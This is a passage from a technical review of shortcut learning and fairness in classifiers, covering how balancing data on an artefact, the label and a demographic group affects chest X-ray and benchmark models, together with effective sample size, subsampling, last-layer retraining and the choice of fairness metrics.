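
The route from the disease to the visible drain, Y → A → X_attr, does not pass through G, so changing the numbers of men and women leaves the drain predictive of the disease.

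Jointly balancing A and Y would remove that clue, provided the disease looks the same with and without a drain. This may not be true, because a working drain re-expands the lung.

### Balancing two variables or three

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, built datasets modelled on the drain case. Unlike the earlier example of a second attribute that nobody balanced, theirs has an artefact whose link to the label is stronger in one group than in the other. In their graph, Y, A and G are unrelated in the population, but all three affect whether an example enters the training set:

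Y → S ← A, with G → S.

As before, S is the selection variable, and selecting on it links A, Y and G. Among the selected examples, A matches Y (both are 0 or both are 1) in 95% of group G=0 and 80% of group G=1. The two groups are the same size, and half of each has Y=1.

A model that predicted Y from A alone would be right 95% of the time in group 0 and 80% in group 1. Balancing on G, or on G and Y together, would change nothing, though this 15-point gap might prompt a developer to try it. Those cells are already equal, so every weight would be 1. Balancing on A alone would also leave every weight at 1. Even giving group 1 all the weight would leave A matching Y 80% of the time.

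Balancing on A and Y does have an effect. Overall, A matches Y in 87.5% of cases, so matching examples get a weight of 0.5 / 0.875 ≈ 0.57 and the rest a weight of 0.5 / 0.125 = 4. With 10,000 examples, the weighted counts are:

| | Original | A and Y balanced | A, Y and G balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| G=0, A matches Y | 4,750 | 2,714 | 2,500 |
| G=0, A differs from Y | 250 | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| G=1, A matches Y | 4,000 | 2,286 | 2,500 |
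| G=1, A differs from Y | 1,000 | 4,000 | 2,500 |
| Share matching in G=0 | 95% | 73% | 50% |
| Share matching in G=1 | 80% | 36% | 50% |

When the data are balanced on A and Y, the artefact does not predict the label in the data as a whole, but it still predicts the label within each group, in opposite directions. A model that could identify the group could predict the label that matches A in group 0 and the opposite label in group 1. It would be right 67% of the time without using any sign of the disease. If the input held no clue about the group, this strategy would be impossible and two-variable balancing would be enough. In chest X-rays, though, a classifier can identify the patient's sex almost perfectly.

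Alloula and colleagues describe the remaining problem as a correlation between G and Y. But half of each group still has a positive label, so G and Y are correlated only among examples with the same value of A.

Balancing all three variables makes the eight combinations of Y, A and G equally common, which removes the association in both groups. It also needs more extreme weights. The rarest examples, those in group 0 where A differs from Y, now get a weight of 10.

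### How close a set of groups can get to unbiased data

The example suggests a way to compare sets of groups before training: ask how near to unbiased data any weights on those groups could bring the training set. Alloula and colleagues measure the distance by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a target distribution U and a weighted distribution Q over the same cells, it is

KL(U ‖ Q) = Σ U(cell) ln[U(cell) / Q(cell)].

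The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical, and it becomes large if Q has very little of something that is common in U. (The paper prints the two distributions in the opposite order, but its figures match this one.)

Here U gives each of the eight cells a probability of 1/8. The original data have two cells of each size, so the divergence is

¼ (ln 0.526 + ln 10 + ln 0.625 + ln 2.5) ≈ 0.527.

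The numbers inside the logarithms are the weights that three-variable balancing would use. Weights on G, or on G and Y, cannot reduce this figure, because they cannot change how often A matches Y within a group. Weights on A and Y can reduce it to 0.113, and weights on all three variables can reduce it to zero.

A standard inequality limits the error on unbiased data to the error on the weighted training data plus √(KL/2), where KL is the divergence. The added term is 0.24 for a divergence of 0.113 and 0.51 for a divergence of 0.527, which makes the second limit no better than guessing. These limits are too loose to predict accuracy, but Alloula and colleagues proposed that the divergence might still rank the sets of groups correctly.

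### Tests on four datasets

They trained 306 models to find out, using four datasets arranged to have the proportions in the example. Ordinary training did much worse once A no longer matched Y more often than chance:

| Data | Y | A | G | Accuracy, biased data | Accuracy, unbiased data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | Even or odd | Background colour | Digit colour | 0.943 | 0.698 |
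| Chest X-rays (CheXpert) | Fluid around the lung | Pacemaker | Sex | 0.898 | 0.659 |
| Faces (CelebA) | Blond hair | Perceived gender | Smiling | 0.954 | 0.865 |
| Online comments (Civil Comments) | Toxic | Mentions gender | Mentions religion | 0.886 | 0.726 |

Two of the methods they tested, resampling and group DRO, change how much each group counts. They tried both methods with 15 ways of forming groups. Some used one, two or all three of the variables, some split existing groups at random, and some included deliberate labelling errors. The next table shows results for a selection of these groupings on unbiased data, averaged over the four datasets and both methods. Accuracy is for the value of G on which the model did worse.

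| Groups | Lowest possible KL | Worst-group accuracy | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | 0.527 | 0.705 | 0.064 |
| G | 0.527 | 0.694 | 0.072 |
| G and Y | 0.527 | 0.699 | 0.074 |
| A | 0.527 | 0.696 | 0.074 |
| Four random groups | 0.527 | 0.693 | 0.075 |
| A matches Y, or not | 0.113 | 0.772 | 0.040 |
| A and Y | 0.113 | 0.779 | 0.032 |
| A, Y and G | 0 | 0.792 | 0.020 |

Grouping by A and Y raised accuracy in the worse-off G group by about 7 points, while grouping by G itself did not improve that group's accuracy. In the most extreme comparison, the group's accuracy was 21 points higher when grouping by A and Y than when grouping by G, and the gap was one-tenth as large. Grouping by all three attributes helped slightly more on average, but the difference was smaller than the variation between training runs.

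The gap figures depend heavily on the digits, where ordinary training left a 19-point gap on unbiased data. The gap was 5 points on the X-rays and less than 1 on the other two datasets. Small gaps are expected because, on unbiased data, a model that followed A alone would be right half the time in both groups.

Alloula and colleagues also tested two methods that change the model itself. DomainInd gives each group its own final classification layer. CFair trains the network to represent examples with the same label similarly across groups. Both methods need examples with both labels in each group, so Alloula and colleagues did not use Y to define the groups. Groups based on A alone generally gave the best results. On the X-rays, they raised DomainInd's AUC by 0.07.

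Across all four methods and four datasets, grouping by G gave worse results than no mitigation in 10 of 16 cases. The weights cannot explain this, since equalising groups that are already equal changes nothing. The losses from resampling and group DRO in the table are also smaller than the variation between runs. Random groups did about as badly, and Alloula and colleagues suggest this is because the methods are somewhat worse than ordinary training on the same data. That would also explain the losses with G. If so, a developer who picks an irrelevant attribute gets worse results with no benefit.

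The lowest possible divergence tracked performance closely, with absolute correlations between 0.73 and 0.97. But most of the 15 sets of groups fall into two clusters, those that use both A and Y and those that do not, so the correlations mainly reflect the first cluster's better performance. Calculating the divergence also requires knowing which artefact is responsible and how common each combination will be when the model is in use. The researchers knew both because they had arranged them in these datasets.

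Balancing on G is still the right choice when the group itself is the problem, for instance when it is under-represented. For some of the diseases that Weng and colleagues studied, the share of women in the training data strongly affected how well models performed for each sex. A gap between men and women looks much the same whether or not the group itself is the problem, so a developer has to investigate the cause before choosing which groups to balance.

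### The cost of labelling the artefact

Hospitals routinely record a patient's sex, but someone has to inspect the images to label drains and pacemakers. Alloula and colleagues could find pacemaker labels for only 4,862 CheXpert images, and had to cut these to 3,225 to get the proportions they wanted. That left about 40 images in each of the two rarest cells. Weights based on so few images can make training unreliable, and each additional yes-or-no variable doubles the number of cells.

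Using finer groups was not harmful in itself. Randomly splitting each A-and-Y group in two changed worst-group accuracy only from 0.779 to 0.778. Replacing "mentions gender" and "mentions religion" with more specific categories in the online comments also made no significant difference. Alloula and colleagues suggest that a developer who is unsure of the cause can therefore divide the data more finely. However, a random split leaves the target proportions unchanged, so this test provides little evidence about splits that create very small cells with large weights.

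Artefact labels can also be useful even with a fair number of errors. Alloula and colleagues assigned between 1% and 50% of the examples to A-and-Y groups at random, in proportion to the groups' original sizes. Resampling and group DRO began to lose accuracy when more than 10% of the assignments were wrong. At 50%, worst-group accuracy was 0.741, still above the 0.705 of ordinary training.

This is because, if a share b of the assignments is random, equalising the groups produces a mixture of correctly balanced data and the original data, in proportions 1 − b and b. With a tenth of the assignments random, A matches Y in 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 87.5% ≈ 54% of the weighted data. With half of them random, the figure is 69%, still well below the original 87.5%. DomainInd was less tolerant of random assignments. On data other than the X-rays, the methods that change the model often did worse than ordinary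 training at every level of error.

Real labelling errors are unlikely to be this random. Pedersen and colleagues used drain labels that a neural network had assigned to NIH images without a pneumothorax. They inspected five images and found drains in three that the network had marked as having none. These drains were all small and near the edge of the image. Five images are too few to estimate an error rate, but errors that always go in one direction could distort the groups more than random ones.

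Labelling only the validation set reduces the labelling work. Just Train Twice, which Alloula and colleagues also tested, trains one model and then a second that gives more weight to the examples the first got wrong. It needs group labels only to choose the best version of the second model. When they chose using group labels based on A and Y, the AUC on unbiased data rose from 0.792 to 0.925 on the digits, from 0.740 to 0.791 on the X-rays and from 0.805 to 0.831 on the comments, but did not change on the faces. When they chose by overall validation accuracy, which requires no group labels, the AUC clearly improved only on the digits.

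Another option is to correct a finished model. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, trained a network on CheXpert images in which 75% of patients with a pneumothorax had a drain, compared with 25% of those without a pneumothorax. They got most of their drain labels from a classifier with an AUC of 0.84, and kept only the images it scored very high or very low. The trained network had an AUC of 0.995 on test images of patients who had both a drain and a pneumothorax or neither. On images of patients who had only one of the two, its AUC was 0.226, so it usually ranked patients with only a drain above patients with only a pneumothorax.

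Kina and Petersen then adjusted the network's outputs separately for images with and without a drain, as if the disease were equally common in both. In theory, joint weights on drain and disease make the same correction during training. After the adjustment, the AUC was 0.73 on both sets of test images. This method requires no retraining, but a person or another model must check each new patient's X-ray for a drain before the network's output can be used.

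## Why a trained model can depart from the causal prediction

The causal results describe an ideal predictor, which has unlimited data and can learn any relation between input and label. A real model learns from a finite sample, and its training procedure and internal representation also affect what it learns. These factors can make rebalancing work less well than the causal graph implies. Occasionally, leaving the data unbalanced has a benefit that the graph does not show.

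### Effective sample size

The usual measure of how much information uneven weights cost is the effective sample size,

ESS = (Σ w)² / Σ w²,

where both sums run over all the examples. *Sensitivity of weighted least squares estimators to omitted variables* (2025) describes it as the number of units that a weighted regression meaningfully uses. With equal weights, it is simply the number of examples.

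The hypothetical dataset of 10,000 examples, with the joint weights worked out earlier, gives:

| Cell | Share of the data | Weight | Sum of weights | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A=0, Y=0 | 47.5% | 0.55 | 2,625 | 1,451 |
| A=0, Y=1 | 2.5% | 9.5 | 2,375 | 22,563 |
| A=1, Y=0 | 5% | 5.25 | 2,625 | 13,781 |
| A=1, Y=1 | 45% | 0.53 | 2,375 | 1,253 |
| Total | 100% | | 10,000 | 39,048 |

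The effective sample size is 10,000² / 39,048, or about 2,560. Almost all of the reduction comes from the two rare cells, which hold 7.5% of the examples but contribute 93% of the squared weights.

Collecting more data of the same kind does not improve the ratio of effective sample size (ESS) to the number of examples. *Logistic Regression Equivalent Weights for Survey Inference* (2026) proves that, for a class of survey weights, this ratio converges to (E[w])² / E[w²]. Here that limit is 0.256, so a developer would need about 39,000 weighted examples to match 10,000 unweighted ones.

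These figures are only a rough guide. *balance* (2023), which describes a software package for weighting survey data, points out that the formula assumes the weights are unrelated to the outcome. Joint weights violate this assumption because they depend on the label. If examples in the rare cells are also noisier, the real loss is larger. The overall figure can also hide a shortage in one cell. In this dataset, the model has only 250 positive examples from group 0 to learn from, however they are weighted.

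Subsampling, which reaches the same proportions without repeating or weighting examples, can keep only about 1,050 of the 10,000. Weighting preserves more than twice as much information by this measure, yet subsampling often gives better results with large networks.

### Subsampling, upsampling and loss weights

Upsampling and loss weights minimise the same average loss in expectation, as *Data augmentation for the generalizability and transportability of fairness* (2026) shows for groups. Subsampling can target the same distribution. However, the three methods give different results when a network is large enough to fit its training data perfectly.

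Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that loss weights influenced networks early in training, but that this influence faded with further passes through the data if the network could classify every training example correctly. L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, restored some of the effect. So did batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network. But Byrd and Lipton saw no principled way to choose a penalty strength that would produce the intended weighting.

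Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, gave a formal account based on margins. An example's margin, m, measures how far it lies on the correct side of the model's decision boundary. For large margins, the cross-entropy loss is close to e^(−m), so an example with weight w contributes

w e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln w)).

Giving an example a weight of w has the same effect as subtracting a fixed amount, ln w, from its margin. In the hypothetical dataset, the largest weight is 18 times the smallest, which is equivalent to a difference of 2.9 in margin. That difference matters when margins are around 3. But a network that already classifies every example correctly can keep reducing its loss by increasing all its margins, and a difference of 2.9 hardly matters when they reach 100.

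Subsampling avoids this problem because it removes examples instead of changing their weights. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) found that, among networks large enough to fit the training data, making the network larger increased worst-group error with weighting and reduced it with subsampling. On CelebA, a large network trained on subsampled data had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for a smaller network trained with weights. Their average errors were almost the same.

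*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) helps explain the benefit. When a classifier separates two classes with the widest possible margin, only the most extreme examples determine where the boundary goes, and those of a larger class tend to lie further out. For a normally distributed feature, the furthest of 5,000 examples in one direction typically lies about 3.7 standard deviations from the mean, compared with 2.8 for 250 examples. The larger class therefore pushes the boundary towards the smaller one, and subsampling it to the same size removes this push. The paper proves that subsampling helps when the distributions have tails, like the normal distribution, but makes no difference when they have none, like the uniform distribution.

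Later research found several ways to preserve the effect of weights. The simplest is to stop training early. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on four kinds of handwritten digit, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Without weights, it learned to tell the common digits apart by step 40 and the rare ones by step 183. With weights, it was learning all the distinctions at a similar pace by step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, weights change the order in which a network learns these distinctions but not the solution it eventually reaches.

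Another option is to change the loss. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) uses a loss that falls as a power of the margin, such as m^(−k), instead of exponentially. Then

w m^(−k) = (m / w^(1/k))^(−k),

so the weight divides the margin by a constant factor, and its effect does not fade as margins grow. In the paper's experiments with weights, this loss gave accuracy better than or similar to that of cross-entropy.

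Weights also keep their effect if the part of the model being trained is too small to fit the data perfectly. This is often true when developers retrain only a network's last layer. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, show that the weights must then be larger than the usual class ratio. If π is the rarer class's share of the data and δ is the number of features divided by the number of examples, the weight that equalises the two classes' error rates is

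ρ = (1−π)/π + [(1−π)/π − 1] × δ/(2π − δ).

With π = 0.2 and δ = 0.2, the weight should be 7, rather than the 4 given by the class ratio. If δ is at least 2π, no finite weight equalises the errors. For two classes whose means are four standard deviations apart, the formulas give an error rate of 5.5% with a weight of 7 and 9.1% after subsampling. The formulas assume normally distributed features and a squared loss, but in tests on real photographs the best weight also rose as the number of examples fell.

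### When class balancing backfires

Class balancing needs no attribute labels, which makes it a tempting substitute for joint balancing. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, found that the effect of class balancing depends heavily on the method. They fine-tuned (continued training) networks that had already been trained on large general datasets. They did not stop early, and trained on CelebA for about three times as long as usual.

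On the CelebA and Civil Comments datasets, upsampling and loss weights caused worst-group accuracy to collapse during training, and it ended no higher than without balancing. LaBonte and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to the smallest cell in the rarer class. In CelebA, this cell contains 1,387 blond men out of more than 160,000 people. Class balancing makes the network see each of them almost six times as often, relative to people without blond hair, so the network may memorise their pictures instead of learning to recognise blond hair on men.

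Subsampling helped on CelebA because it discarded only people without blond hair, which raised the share of blond men from 0.9% to 2.9%. It hurt performance on Waterbirds, a dataset of land and water birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds. Land birds are the larger class, but only 184 of them appear on water. Cutting the number of land birds to match the number of water birds leaves about 56 of these pictures and lowers their share of the data from 3.8% to 2.5%.

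As a compromise, LaBonte and colleagues suggest discarding some of the larger class and then upsampling the smaller one. This gave the best worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds (81.1%) and Civil Comments (77.6%), while plain subsampling was best on CelebA (74.1%). Choosing the method by its worst-class accuracy, which requires no attribute labels, selected the same method for each dataset. With suitable class balancing, larger pre-trained networks generally had better worst-group accuracy, so the harm from size found in the 2020 study does not extend to all large models.

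Class balancing leaves label and attribute associated, so these failures do not contradict the causal theory. But in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) report the same collapse after balancing label and attribute jointly, with equal cells. In an appendix, they report that worst-group accuracy fell sharply on CelebA and Civil Comments with either upsampling or loss weights, and on MultiNLI with loss weights.

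The conclusion in the same passage that most group-balancing methods "do not exhibit degradation" is hard to reconcile with these results. The dataset-by-dataset descriptions are more specific and match the caption, so they are probably more reliable. If so, the failure of joint weights in a large network is weak evidence that the causal graph is wrong. A developer should first try subsampling or stopping training earlier.

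### Whether the last layer can ignore the attribute

A network's last layer can use only what the earlier layers pass on to it. Proposition 4.4 of Schrouff and colleagues concerns how close a fitted model must come to the predictor that uses only X_core. If it stays within ε/2 of that predictor on every distribution related by correlation shift, then its risks on any two of those distributions differ by at most ε. The reason is that the core-feature predictor has the same risk everywhere, and each of the model's risks is within ε/2 of it. (The paper measures closeness by the expected label, but this argument needs closeness in loss.)

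To apply this to a network, we can write the model as f(X) = h(R), where R is its internal representation and h is its last layer. The last layer must be able to keep the information about X_core while ignoring X_attr and X_mix. If h is linear, a linear operation must be enough to remove the information about X_attr and X_mix. Schrouff and colleagues point out that balancing the data cannot guarantee this.

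For example, suppose a core feature c always equals the label, and c and the attribute a are each either +1 or −1. If the representation is (c, a), the last layer can use the first number and ignore the second. If it is (c × a, a), it contains the same information, because multiplying the two numbers gives c. But a linear layer can't multiply its inputs, so it can classify at most three of the four combinations of c and a correctly. Its worst-group accuracy is therefore zero, even on balanced data.

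Schrouff and colleagues looked for this problem in CelebA. A network trained from scratch on 4,096 balanced pictures had a worst-group accuracy of 0.674. Pre-training on ImageNet, a large collection of general photographs, raised this to 0.726, but the gain was smaller than the variation between runs. The equalized-odds gap fell only slightly, from 0.125 to 0.111. They concluded that the representation was probably not the main problem, and that another attribute linked to hair colour was a more likely cause.

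### Last-layer retraining

Last-layer retraining is a more direct test of what a representation contains. A developer trains a network as usual, freezes everything except the last layer, and retrains that layer on held-out data. This can succeed only if the earlier layers have learned the core features. The best-known version uses held-out data with equally sized cells. Earlier research found that retraining could raise worst-group accuracy even when the held-out data were as imbalanced as the training data.

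Hill and colleagues tested two explanations. The first was neural collapse, in which a network's representations of all training examples in a class shrink towards a single point. The largest cell in each class would dominate that point and bias the last layer. Held-out examples would not have collapsed, so retraining on them might produce a wide-margin boundary that treats the cells more equally.

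The evidence did not support this. Even after more than three times the usual training, the networks showed no clear collapse, and their representations varied by similar amounts on training and held-out data. The retrained layer was still far from the widest-margin solution after ten times the usual number of steps. The smallest margin in a cell also predicted accuracy in that cell poorly, with correlations between −0.14 and 0.53.

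The second explanation was that the held-out data in the earlier research had been better balanced in practice. Hill and colleagues varied the ratio of small to large cells from 0.05 to 1 in both stages, keeping the amount of data fixed. Retraining the last layer clearly improved on ordinary training only when the held-out set was better balanced than the original training set. It gave much the same worst-group accuracy as training a whole network at the held-out set's ratio. The two methods' results had an average correlation above 0.9 on Waterbirds and Civil Comments, about 0.75 on CelebA and about 0.8 on MultiNLI. Each correlation uses only five ratios, so the similarity of the accuracies is better evidence.

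On MultiNLI, however, worst-group accuracy fell as the cells approached equal size. Hill and colleagues cite earlier research in which keeping the large cells over-represented gave the best results on this dataset.

Retraining with class balancing could also repair networks damaged by poor balancing. On CelebA, it brought a network trained with class weights back to about the accuracy of the best class-balanced network. This suggests that the earlier collapse mostly affected the last layer and that the representation still contained usable core features.

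The choice of rebalancing method matters even when retraining only the last layer. When Hill and colleagues equalised the cells for retraining on CelebA, subsampling consistently beat upsampling and loss weights. This appears to conflict with Stromberg and colleagues' theory, in which weighting beats subsampling, but that theory concerns two classes, and weighting's advantage depends on using weights larger than the usual ratio.

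### When more imbalance helps

Imbalance can even help a network learn the right rule. In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) trained very small transformers, the type of network used in language models, on sequences of five whole numbers from 0 to 19. The label was whether the sum was odd or even. The shortcut was whether the largest number was odd or even, and they varied how often the shortcut matched the label in training. They tested each network on 2,048 sequences where the shortcut was always wrong, and counted a run as successful if the network ever got all of them right.

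| Shortcut correct in training | Successful runs, one layer | Successful runs, two layers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (balanced) | 10 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| 70% | 2 of 30 | 13 of 30 |
| 90% | 0 of 30 | 23 of 30 |

The one-layer network in the table had one attention head (a component that selects which numbers to use), and the two-layer network had two per layer. The sum determines the label at all three settings, so the ideal predictor is the same in every row, and the differences must come from training.

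Chou and Hoang propose that the two-layer network learns the shortcut first. Once it correctly classifies the 90% of examples that fit the shortcut, those examples contribute almost no loss, and the other 10% dominate further learning. At the end of training, the signal from these exceptions was about 17 times as strong as the signal from the rest, whereas the two were roughly equal on balanced data. The extra signal appears to push the network towards the true rule. A one-layer network may lack the capacity to learn that rule while it still uses the shortcut. These measurements fit the explanation, but Chou and Hoang did not test it by intervening on the signal.

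The benefit of imbalance also depended on the task. With numbers below 11, the two-layer network already succeeded in all ten runs on balanced data. In a harder version with three possible labels, imbalance raised the success rate of two-layer networks to at most 27%, while a one-layer network reached 50%. With a stronger penalty on large parameters, 21 of 30 two-layer runs succeeded at the 90% setting, but 15 of those later went back to relying mostly on the shortcut. Chou and Hoang did not test loss weights or subsampling on an imbalanced dataset, so their results do not show that either method would have done worse than leaving the data alone.

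## Choosing the test population and the error measure

Even a perfectly trained model can make more errors on one group than on another, because one group may have more cases that are hard to predict. Whether rebalancing makes a model fairer therefore depends on which errors a developer counts and which people they test the model on.

### Gaps that no weights can remove

Suppose two groups have the same relation between inputs and label, but one consists of clear cases and the other of hard ones. The best possible predictor is right 95% of the time in the first group and 70% of the time in the second. Group weights do not change this predictor, and neither do joint weights if positive labels are equally common in the two groups. To equalise accuracy at 70%, the model would have to give the less likely answer for about 28% of the clear cases.

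*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (2018) splits a group's error into bias, variance and noise. Bias here means error from a model too inflexible to fit the group, variance is error from limited training data, and noise is error that remains because the inputs do not fully determine the label. In the example, the whole gap is noise, so it will shrink only if the developer measures something new, such as the result of a further test for the hard cases. *No-Free-Fairness* (2026) shows more generally that if a problem is inherently uncertain for one group, no decision rule can combine high overall performance with equal outcomes.

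People do not necessarily see such a gap as unfair. In an experiment in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (2026), some participants learned that achievable accuracy differed by 10% between two racial groups. On average, they gave the highest fairness rating to a model with the same difference. Participants without this information preferred another model.

### Which measures should be equal

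A common fairness check computes a measure for each group and treats any difference as a fault. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, worked out when an ideal predictor would pass such a check. They start with data that represent the population and consider four ways groups can differ. The table shows which properties each causal graph guarantees.

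| Graph | What differs between groups | Same score means same risk | Equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal, covariate shift | The inputs, P(X) | Yes | No |
| Causal, outcome shift | The mapping, P(Y \| X) | Only if the model receives A | No |
| Anti-causal, label shift | Prevalence, P(Y) | Only if the model receives A | Only if it does not |
| Anti-causal, presentation shift | Appearance, P(X \| Y) | Only if the model receives A | No |

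"Same score means same risk" is the stronger version of predictive parity, Y ⟂ A | f(X), which researchers also call sufficiency. The example with clear and hard cases is a covariate shift. None of the four graphs guarantees equal accuracy.

One of Pfohl and colleagues' simulations, a label shift, shows how much the measures can disagree. It has two groups of equal size, with positive labels for 50% of one and 10% of the other. The single input is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around a mean of 1 for positives and −1 for negatives. With a cut-off of 50%, these settings imply the following results for ideal predictors:

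| | Without A: 50% group | Without A: 10% group | With A: 50% group | With A: 10% group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 90% | 84% | 93% |
| True positive rate | 72% | 72% | 84% | 46% |
| False positive rate | 8% | 8% | 16% | 2% |
| Positive predictions that are correct | 90% | 51% | 84% | 74% |

Giving the model group membership (A) makes it more accurate for both groups, but it then misses more than half of the positives in the group with 10% prevalence. Joint balancing replaces each group's prevalence with the overall 30%, which makes the model that receives A the same as the one that does not. A developer who measures true positive rates would see a 38-point gap between the groups disappear, while one who measures accuracy on the same people would see it fall by 2 to 3 points in both groups.

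### Controlling for differences between groups

Pfohl and colleagues propose a way to check whether a known difference between groups explains a gap. The developer chooses a control variable V, such as the inputs, the label or the model's score. They then average the performance measure m over the whole population, weighting each person by P(A=a | V), so that V has the same distribution as in group a. If M_a is this weighted average, the test statistic is

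T_a = E[m | A=a] − M_a.

If T_a is zero for every group, differences in V can account for the gap.

For example, suppose clear cases make up 80% of group 0 and 20% of group 1, and the groups are the same size. The best possible accuracy is then 0.90 for group 0 and 0.75 for group 1. Weighting the whole population to match group 1's mix of cases also gives 0.75, so T_1 is zero and the difference in mix explains the gap.

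Which variable to control for depends on the causal graph. For a model that does not receive group membership as an input, controlling for the inputs explains the gap under covariate shift, and controlling for the label explains it under label shift. Neither is enough under outcome or presentation shift. For an ideal model that does receive group membership, controlling for the model's score is enough in all four cases. Simulations with 50,000 training and 20,000 test examples each generally matched these predictions.

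T_1 can be zero even when the model could be better. Suppose poor training has left the model only 60% accurate on hard cases instead of 70%. Accuracy in group 1 falls to 0.67, but so does the weighted average, so T_1 stays at zero. The test is also of little use if the input identifies the group, because each region of the input space then contains only one group, and controlling for the inputs appears to explain any gap. This seriously limits the test for chest X-rays, which usually reveal the patient's sex.

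Pfohl and colleagues also tried the method on census survey data from California. One task was to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, using records of about 950,000 people. In these data, 50% of White people and 20% of Hispanic people earned more than that. The other task was to predict whether people under 65 with low incomes had public health insurance, using about 729,000 records.

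Differences in the inputs explained more of the performance gaps for income than for insurance, where they generally did not explain the gaps. Giving the model a person's race and ethnicity improved income predictions only slightly, but it improved insurance predictions for nearly every group. Income is therefore closer to a covariate shift, in which group weights have little effect on the ideal predictor.

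### When the test data are a biased selection

Selection into the dataset can make a comparison between groups misleading. Suppose half the cases in each group are clear and half are hard, and the best possible accuracy is 0.825 in both groups. If clear cases from group 1 rarely reach the hospital that supplies the data, so that 80% of the group's recorded cases are hard, the best model's measured accuracy for group 1 will be 0.75, even though its accuracy across all cases is the same for both groups.

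A test of whether the same score means the same risk across groups would still give the right answer here, because selection did not depend on the label. The test can fail when selection depends on both label and group. In another of Pfohl and colleagues' simulations, the dataset includes 80% of the negatives in each group, but 50% of the positives in group 0 and 25% of those in group 1. This multiplies the odds of a positive label by 0.625 in group 0 and by 0.3125 in group 1.

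An ideal model trained on these data with A as an input passes the test. Among people in the dataset with a score of 38%, 38% of each group are positive. In the full population, people with that score have a 50% risk in group 0 and a 67% risk in group 1. Accuracy and the share of positive predictions that are correct are also wrong when measured on the dataset. True and false positive rates are still correct, because this kind of selection does not change P(X | Y, A), but they would be wrong too if selection also depended on the inputs. The dataset does not reveal which kind of selection occurred, so a developer needs outside knowledge to tell.

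### Two populations to aim for

In *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, Jones and colleagues distinguish two goals that researchers often confuse. One is to predict well for every group in the population the training data came from. The other is to predict well in a population without some unfair influence that shaped those data, which requires first deciding which influences are unfair.

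The label-shift simulation shows why the goals conflict. On the original population, the model that receives group membership as an input is more accurate for both groups than the jointly balanced model. But if the difference in prevalence disappears and 30% of each group is positive, the balanced model is right 86% of the time in both groups, while the other model is right only 84% and 83% of the time.

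Experiments on real data show similar reversals. *Does enforcing fairness mitigate biases caused by subpopulation shift?* (2020) compared an ordinary classifier with one trained under a fairness constraint, using the COMPAS reoffending data. The constrained classifier was 1.8% more accurate on unbiased test data, while the ordinary one was 0.8% more accurate on data with the same bias as the training set. *ABCFair* (2024) used school performance data with both biased and unbiased labels. Among models trained on the biased labels, the fairer ones were less accurate when tested on biased labels but more accurate when tested on unbiased ones.

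A developer should choose the target population before comparing models. Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019) prove in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* that some ideal distribution always exists on which fairness and accuracy do not conflict. Finding such a distribution is therefore no evidence that it resembles the population the model will be used on.

### Why removing group information is futile on the same population

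Fair representation learning trains a network so that its internal representation, R, contains no information about the group. Jones and colleagues prove that this cannot achieve two aims at once if the training and test data come from the same population. The method is effective if it removes information about the group that ordinary training would have kept. It is harmless if R still contains everything the input reveals about the label in the test population. The proof has three steps:

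1. If the method is effective, X_attr must help to predict the label in the training data, even when X_core is known. Otherwise, a well-trained ordinary model would have ignored X_attr, leaving nothing to remove.
2. If the method is harmless, X_attr must add nothing to X_core in the test data. A representation that is independent of the group can use only X_core, so it would lose any extra information in X_attr.
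3. If the two datasets have the same distribution, X_attr must both add something and add nothing, which is a contradiction.

The first step does not account for cases where X_core itself differs between groups, as it does with clear and hard cases. The result still holds if ordinary training keeps only what it needs for the best prediction. A harmless representation must contain enough information to work out that prediction. If the representation is independent of the group, so is the prediction, and ordinary training would already have kept no group information. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained on too little data may keep irrelevant information, so removing it could help.

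They trained 660 models on medical images, using the eleven combinations of dataset and attribute from their earlier work on separability. When training and test data came from the same population, removing group information either lowered accuracy or left it about the same. They then added a bias to the training data and tested the models on data without that bias. Removing group information helped the disadvantaged group only when the bias was a difference in presentation and the group was easy to identify from the images. When the group was hard to identify, removing the information substantially lowered accuracy for both groups.

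Reweighting the training data cannot reduce the ideal predictor's average loss on the original population, because that loss is already as low as possible. If the input identifies the group, reweighting cannot reduce the loss within any group either, for the same reason.

But R can still carry information about the group after rebalancing, and the proof does not rule out weights shifting error between groups when the input leaves the group uncertain, as in the earlier example of tumours in dense tissue. Rebalancing can therefore reduce error for the worse-off group even on the original population, while increasing it for the other group. Weights may also help a real model trained on limited data, a case that a result about ideal predictors does not cover.

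### Levelling down

The gap in error rates between two groups can shrink without helping the worse-off group. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, use the term "levelling down" for closing a gap by making the better-off group worse off without helping the other. Their example is a screening system that misses more future lung cancers in Black patients than in white patients. Its developers can catch more of these cancers by classifying borderline Black patients as high risk, but this causes more false alarms. Once the extra false alarms become unacceptable, the developers can still narrow the gap by reclassifying some white patients from high to low risk, but the system then misses more cancers in white patients without catching any more in Black patients.

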